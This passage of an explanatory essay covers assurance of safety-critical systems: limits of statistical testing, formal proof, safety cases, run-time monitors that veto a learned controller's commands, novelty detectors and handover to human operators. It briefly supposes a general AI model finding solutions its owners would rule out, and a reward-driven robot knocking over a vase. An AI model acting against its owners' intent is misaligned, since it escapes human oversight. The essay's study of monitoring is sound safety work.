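After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 successes, the failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. After eight, the number in the *SRT-H* gallbladder test, the bound is 31 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 trials if none fails, or 473 if one does.

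The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the pump completes 3,000 test infusions without error, which puts the bound at 0.1 per cent, but nobody changes the bag during any of them. If nurses on real wards change to a bag of a stronger drug in one infusion out of 100, and the patient gets the wrong dose each time, the true failure rate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the bound. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound without changing the true rate. The trials must also be independent, because repeating one simulated infusion 3,000 times provides little more information than running it once.

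Somebody must also decide what counts as a failure. A test that compares the pump's flow with its setting would pass the infusion with the stronger drug, because the pump delivered the volume the nurse requested.

### One failure in a billion hours

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the rule requires about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, uses a stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single machine would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 machines running together, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

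Engineers can also correct errors as they find them and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six errors. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 errors to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

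Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version is wrong once in a million inputs and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared errors than independence would predict. Such shared errors are common-cause failures, and a likely reason for them is that programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

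No practical test can show that errors are independent when failures are this rare. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no shared failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

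Testing can still support less demanding reliability targets. If a shutdown system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands, about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure are enough, provided they resemble real ones. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest".

### Estimating the chance of something new

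Records from use can also help estimate how much remains unseen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 pump fault reports into kinds, and 60 of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6 per cent.

This is because 60 of the 1,000 reports are each the only one of their kind. If each report was equally likely to have arrived last, there was a 6 per cent chance that the last one was of a new kind. The next report should have nearly the same chance.

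The estimate fails if conditions change. New software can introduce faults that are absent from old reports, just as payment holidays in 2020 created a kind of loan record that earlier data lacked. The estimate also fails if staff report faults selectively, and they cannot report faults that nobody notices. It also depends on how staff sort faults into kinds. If they count the same fault on two wards as two kinds, more kinds appear only once and the estimate rises.

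Even if the 6 per cent figure is correct, it does not show how serious the new faults will be or how many kinds remain. There could be 60 unseen kinds that each account for one report in 1,000, or 6,000 that each account for one in 100,000. The second case resembles the long list of rare road hazards that Koopman and Widen describe, where fixing a few makes little difference. A hospital could tell which case applies by continuing to collect reports, since the share of reports describing a new kind of fault would fall quickly with 60 unseen kinds and hardly at all with 6,000.

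### What formal proof adds

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input its model allows. For the pump, engineers might prove that the software never commands a speed above a fixed limit, whatever buttons the nurse presses, in any order. No number of tests could establish this, because the possible sequences of presses are endless. A proof also covers rare sequences, which tests are least likely to include.

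The proof depends on the assumptions that the property is the right one and that the model matches the machine. A theorem that the pump delivers the set volume remains true when the bag contains the stronger drug and the patient gets four times the dose. A proof about the software's commands does not cover a motor that runs by itself after an electrical fault. Engineers can reduce the risk of proving the wrong property by turning STPA findings into properties to prove, such as "the pump never restarts after a bag change until the nurse confirms the concentration". The proof then covers every path through the software, but only for hazards that the analysis found.

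Butler and Finelli add that, at the highest levels of reliability, engineers cannot determine by experiment whether proving a program correct works better than running several versions of it. The failures engineers would need to compare are too rare to observe, so they have to choose between the methods by reasoning or by extrapolating from less reliable systems.

### Arguing that the list is long enough

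A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a claim as an assertion about the system, evidence as the facts that support it, and an argument as the link between them. Because "the pump is adequately safe" is too vague to test, engineers replace it with a narrower claim, such as "the pump meets its safety requirements". To justify the replacement, they then need a side claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

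For the infusion pump, engineers might support the claim of completeness with two independent hazard analyses, several years of incident reports and a comparison with official lists. The American regulator publishes one of these lists. According to RegDesk's *FDA Guidance on Infusion Pumps* (2021), the list describes the main hazards, including drug delivery errors, and the regulator expects a maker's safety case to show that the maker has dealt with them.

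Reviewers then look for reasons to doubt a claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. Some suggest that the claim is false, such as a report of an overdose that fits none of the listed hazards. Others only weaken the support for the claim, such as the fact that both groups in the warfarin study had used the same diagram. The engineers could answer that objection with a third analysis based on a wider diagram. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, in which they try to show that the system is unsafe. This gives somebody a reason to look for what the original case left out.

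All this makes completeness a claim that others can challenge and records why the engineers thought they had searched enough, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete. The quality of the result depends on whether the reviewers are independent and have time to look for defeaters. A maker that writes the case mainly to get approval has little reason to search for them thoroughly.

### Whether the list has to be complete

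Defenders of current practice reply that a list need not be complete if the remaining risk is small enough. The car standard ISO 21448 treats undiscovered scenarios this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software's reliability helps show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, a test used in British safety law. He thinks such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

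The reply is strong where a measurable rate of failure is tolerable. If 3,000 infusions chosen at random from real ward use cause no harm, the 0.1 per cent bound covers all hazards together, including those nobody listed. But a hospital group that gives 100,000 infusions a year could still harm about 100 patients a year within that bound. To reduce that number to one, the group would need evidence from 300,000 infusions without harm.

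For rarer and more serious harms, designers can limit what any failure could do. Knight Capital needed a limit of this kind on its total exposure. Suppose the pump takes a syringe that holds less than a dangerous dose. No fault in the keypad, motor or software can then give the patient an overdose from that syringe, so nobody has to list the faults. This protection assumes that the pharmacy fills every syringe at the same strength. Staff can check that assumption much more easily than they can prove a list of faults complete, but they have to keep checking it. If a new supplier's syringes contain a stronger solution, the limit no longer protects the patient, even though the pump runs exactly as before.

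## What a system can do when no instruction fits: stop, hand over or judge

A syringe too small to hold a dangerous dose of one drug can still hold a dangerous dose of a stronger one. Engineers therefore try to combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth that nuclear plants also use. Suppose an infusion pump delivers a painkiller that slows breathing. The software blocks any rate above a maximum, the syringe limits the total volume, a sensor on the patient sounds an alarm if breathing slows, and a nurse is close enough to respond.

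A stronger solution gets past both of the first two layers because they measure volume. The breathing sensor still works because it measures the effect on the patient. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly argues that extra copies of a learned program tend to share its design faults, so engineers get more protection from combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

Layers can also contradict each other. In July 2002 an airliner's automatic collision-avoidance system gave its crew one instruction and an air traffic controller gave them another. They followed the controller and collided with another aircraft near Lake Constance. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) reports that ten years later some crews still disregarded the system in favour of a controller, occasionally with good reason. Designers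 therefore have to decide in advance which layer prevails.

When no instruction fits, a system can stop, hand control to a person, or work out for itself what its makers would have wanted.

### Stopping while it is still possible

Run-time assurance lets a complex controller operate a machine for as long as a simpler one could still rescue it. In the usual arrangement, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the main controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. A monitor checks each of its commands, and a backup controller takes over if a command would lead to a state the backup could not recover from. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture, a widely used version, as a safe way to test new controllers on dangerous equipment.

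Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the switching rule with a car driving towards a wall. A monitor that checked only whether the car had hit the wall would act too late, because no controller can stop a car that is two feet away and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The monitor therefore has to check whether the car could still stop.

Suppose the main controller commands a steady speed of 20 metres a second, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres a second every second. The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. Every tenth of a second, the monitor calculates where the main controller's next command would put the car. If the car could still stop in time from there, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise it applies the brakes.

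| Distance to wall now | Distance after the next step | Distance needed to stop | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 28 m | 25 m | Allow |
| 28 m | 26 m | 25 m | Allow |
| 26 m | 24 m | 25 m | Brake |

The car stops one metre from the wall. The monitor allows a step only if the car could still brake in time afterwards, so braking is always available as a backup if the next command is dangerous. The rule therefore works without anyone having to predict why the main controller might drive at a wall.

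The calculation still depends on how well the brakes work. On ice that halves their effect, the car would need 50 metres to stop. The monitor would still brake at 26 metres, and the car would hit the wall at about 50 kilometres an hour. Engineers can add a margin, or have the monitor calculate with the worst grip they consider possible, but in either case somebody has to choose the figure.

An American system for fighter aircraft, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has used this method since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. Without any information about the pilot's condition, the system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering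 less than 3,000 feet above the terrain.

The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. To find out what counted as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. It also must not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The fallback therefore needs its own specification, which could also have gaps.

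A backup controller also needs a safe state in which to put the system. A car can stop at the roadside, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps by circling. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe a driverless taxi in San Francisco that halted on tram tracks in September 2022 and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Stopping is safe in a car park but could be dangerous on tram tracks.

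Some conditions don't require a system to stop completely. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, argue that ordinary decisions should also use a monitor's output, so that a car with a weakened sensor could, for example, slow down and avoid overtaking. They would keep a separate fallback for critical errors, because ordinary decisions can take seconds.

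Engineers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. In the traditional Simplex design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's version retrains the learned controller after it proposes something unsafe and can later return control to it. One test case was an artificial pancreas, where a permanent switch to a cruder controller could worsen the patient's treatment.

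*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the same general approach for learned software in machines, which is to restrict what the learned controller may do instead of trying to verify it completely. This suits a reactor or a trading firm well, because engineers can measure power, temperature or total exposure. It is harder to apply where software interprets pictures, because nobody can write down a limit that separates the images it will read correctly from those it will misread.

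### Recognising an unfamiliar case

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with novelty monitors, which compare each new input with the main model's training data. The first difficulty is that when novel cases are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one case in 10,000 is novel, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of novel cases while raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million cases, it would detect 99 of the 100 novel ones but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 ordinary cases.

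The 99 per cent detection rate is also hard to establish. By the rule for runs of successes, a tester would need about 300 novel cases without a miss, but once engineers have collected 300 examples of a condition, it is no longer unforeseen. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that later detectors may become good only at detecting the anomalies in published tests, and recommends holding back whole families of anomalies. The paper's own idea, comparing how likely a change looks forwards and backwards in time, did not improve detection.

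In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three simple monitors on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operating domain. The second compared the picture's brightness, colour and detail with those of the training images. The third checked the model's internal values for patterns unlike those of its correct answers. The table gives the results as percentages of all 2,212 computer-generated pictures.

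| Monitors in use | Model wrong, picture rejected | Model wrong, picture accepted | Model right, picture rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Picture properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught 48 per cent of the model's errors, but they rejected 41 per cent of all the pictures. Rejecting 41 per cent at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The model was wrong on about 18 per cent of the pictures they accepted, compared with 20 per cent of all pictures without any monitor. The monitor of internal values did best compared with random rejection, catching about twice as many errors.

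These monitors were basic, and more elaborate ones may do better. The first was also meant to reject pictures from outside the operating domain, even when the model read them correctly. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many good pictures for safety-critical use. When they added light electronic noise, the second monitor rejected 99.8 per cent of the pictures, although the model still read 68 per cent of them correctly. In such noise, an aircraft with that monitor would be safe from misreadings but would detect almost no runways.

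Surgical images pose a different problem, because a model can be more confident about instruments it has never seen than about familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 novelty detectors on medical images, some of them from gallbladder operations. Several of the detectors rely on a model being less confident about things it has not seen. In this test, the model that identified instruments was 79 per cent confident, on average, when it labelled familiar ones as "grasper". It gave the same label, with 94 per cent confidence, to some robotic instruments from pig kidney operations, which it had never seen. A rule that stopped the system at low confidence would have let these unfamiliar instruments through more readily.

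The best detector ranked pictures with unfamiliar instruments as stranger than ordinary ones 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Being tuned partly on unfamiliar pictures gave it an advantage. For smoke from burnt tissue, it scored only 65. Gutbrod and colleagues think this is because the underlying model had learned to focus on instruments and recorded little about the background. Such a detector may miss a change that would matter to a surgeon but doesn't affect the model's present task.

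*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a newer detector that distinguishes familiar scans from unfamiliar ones. It outperformed its main rivals on three-dimensional scans, but when its threshold was set to classify 95 per cent of one class correctly, it misclassified about 68 per cent of the other.

For now, these monitors seem better suited to flagging cases for later human review than to stopping a machine. A lender can set aside a few hundred unusual applications each day at little cost, but a surgeon whose robot stopped a hundred times for every real problem would soon switch the monitor off.

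### Handing over to a person

Designers often hand the cases a machine cannot handle to its operator. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this works badly. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't think how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of the hardest jobs and less practice than before.

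Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, and the next generation of operators may never acquire it. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency must act without that preparation.

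Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Automatic controllers can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until they no longer can, which is why she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

The time people need depends heavily on whether they must diagnose a problem or just react. The trained crews at Davis-Besse and Forsmark took 20 minutes or more to work out what to do. In road traffic, people have only seconds. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian, the first such death recorded. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, according to Thieme and colleagues. The driver was supposed to take over but was looking at a phone. An attentive driver can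 do a lot in that time, but this one first had to look up and understand what was happening.

Bainbridge suggests matching the response to the speed of the failure. If an operator has several minutes to work out what is wrong, manual shutdown is acceptable. If the failure takes a few seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures between these speeds, operators can gain time with actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she favours doing it automatically.

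Experiments on whether automation improves people's performance have had mixed results. In one that Bainbridge reports, operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people controlling a single process did better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator the autopilot improved performance. Automation seems to help most when the workload is high.

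Sometimes nobody knows that a handover is needed. In February 2009 a Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty altimeter on the captain's side. According to Feary and Roth, the crew knew about the fault but did not realise that the automatic throttle was using the faulty readings. The throttle cut the engines' thrust too far, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The cockpit display showed the same message for what the throttle was doing as for what the crew expected it to do, so it did not prompt them to take over in time.

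People can also do things that no procedure covers. At Fukushima, operators who had lost their instruments connected car batteries to sensors to get reactor readings. Feary and Roth conclude that designers too often treat people as the weak link and overlook their ability to adapt. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and calls the variability of human performance an indispensable asset, without which training, procedures and automation would not work. The operators at Three Mile Island were also adapting when they cut the injection of cooling water, so variability is an asset only if people have good information and enough time to use it.

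Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to work out what to do when no instruction fits. She recommends letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate an unknown fault, but they can teach general strategies using faults that trainees have never heard of. The most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get so little experience at work. A lender that sends staff only the applications its model cannot handle creates the same problem, because staff no longer see the routine cases that would have kept their judgement in practice.

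### Filling the gaps as a court would

People routinely act on incomplete instructions, and contracts are a well-studied example. A contract cannot specify what each side must do in every event, because some events are too unlikely to be worth including and nobody foresees others. If the parties dispute something the contract omits, a court can supply an implied term, such as what reasonable people in that trade would have agreed.

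In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare instructions to machines with incomplete contracts. They describe a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward does not cover vases. A human worker with the same written instructions would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply what the instructions leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI that can draw on the same shared norms, instead of trying to write a complete reward.

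The comparison works well for some trading failures. Knight Capital's router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, which no norm of the business would have allowed, and anyone who understood what a customer order is for would have stopped it. The comparison is less helpful when the system lacks a fact. The operators at Fukushima wanted to cool the reactor and had no doubt that everyone else did too, but they could not tell which of the isolation condenser's valves were open.

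Courts have advantages over an automated controller. They hear both sides, take months over a decision and can be corrected on appeal. They usually decide who should pay for a harm that has already happened, whereas a surgical robot has to choose before it cuts. Workers also have a reason to consider what their employer would want, since one who breaks a vase may lose the job, while a machine's training has to supply that motive.

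### Whether general AI models can judge

General AI models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which includes discussion of the norms that a court would apply. They could also do some of what Bainbridge thought people could not, since a program's attention does not lapse after half an hour. A common objection is that such models may fail at tasks unlike their training data, which researchers test with problems meant to be new to the model.

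In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

A high score on such games would be good evidence that a model can work out rules nobody gave it, but much weaker evidence that it would judge safely in a nuclear plant or an operating theatre. A player learns a game by making wrong moves, which do little harm, but a surgeon cannot cut an artery to find out what it supplies. The screen also shows the player what matters in the game, whereas no instrument at Three Mile Island showed the water level in the core. A game has one aim, but a crew dealing with a burst steam generator tube has to balance cooling the core against releasing radioactive steam. Finally, a score is an average, so even 99.9 per cent would allow one failure in a thousand, which is far too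 many for decisions that could kill someone.

A model that is good at finding unexpected solutions may also find ones that its owners would have ruled out. Engineers could therefore let a general model propose actions and have a separate monitor check each one, as in run-time assurance. During a fault that no procedure covers, the model might suggest opening a valve. The monitor would calculate whether the backup system could still cool the reactor, and block the command if it could not. The model could sometimes be wrong, as long as the monitor's sensors and calculations were always right. This offers little protection where engineers cannot calculate the consequences, as with most cuts in soft tissue, or where the harm depends on how other people react, as in a bank run.

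Bainbridge's advice on training suggests a better test than puzzles. Examiners could connect a model to a plant simulator and introduce faults kept out of every published document. They would record how many faults it resolves, how many harmful actions it takes along the way, and how often it asks for help when it should. Testing human crews on the same faults would show whether the model's judgement is better or worse than that of the people who now have to act when no instruction fits.
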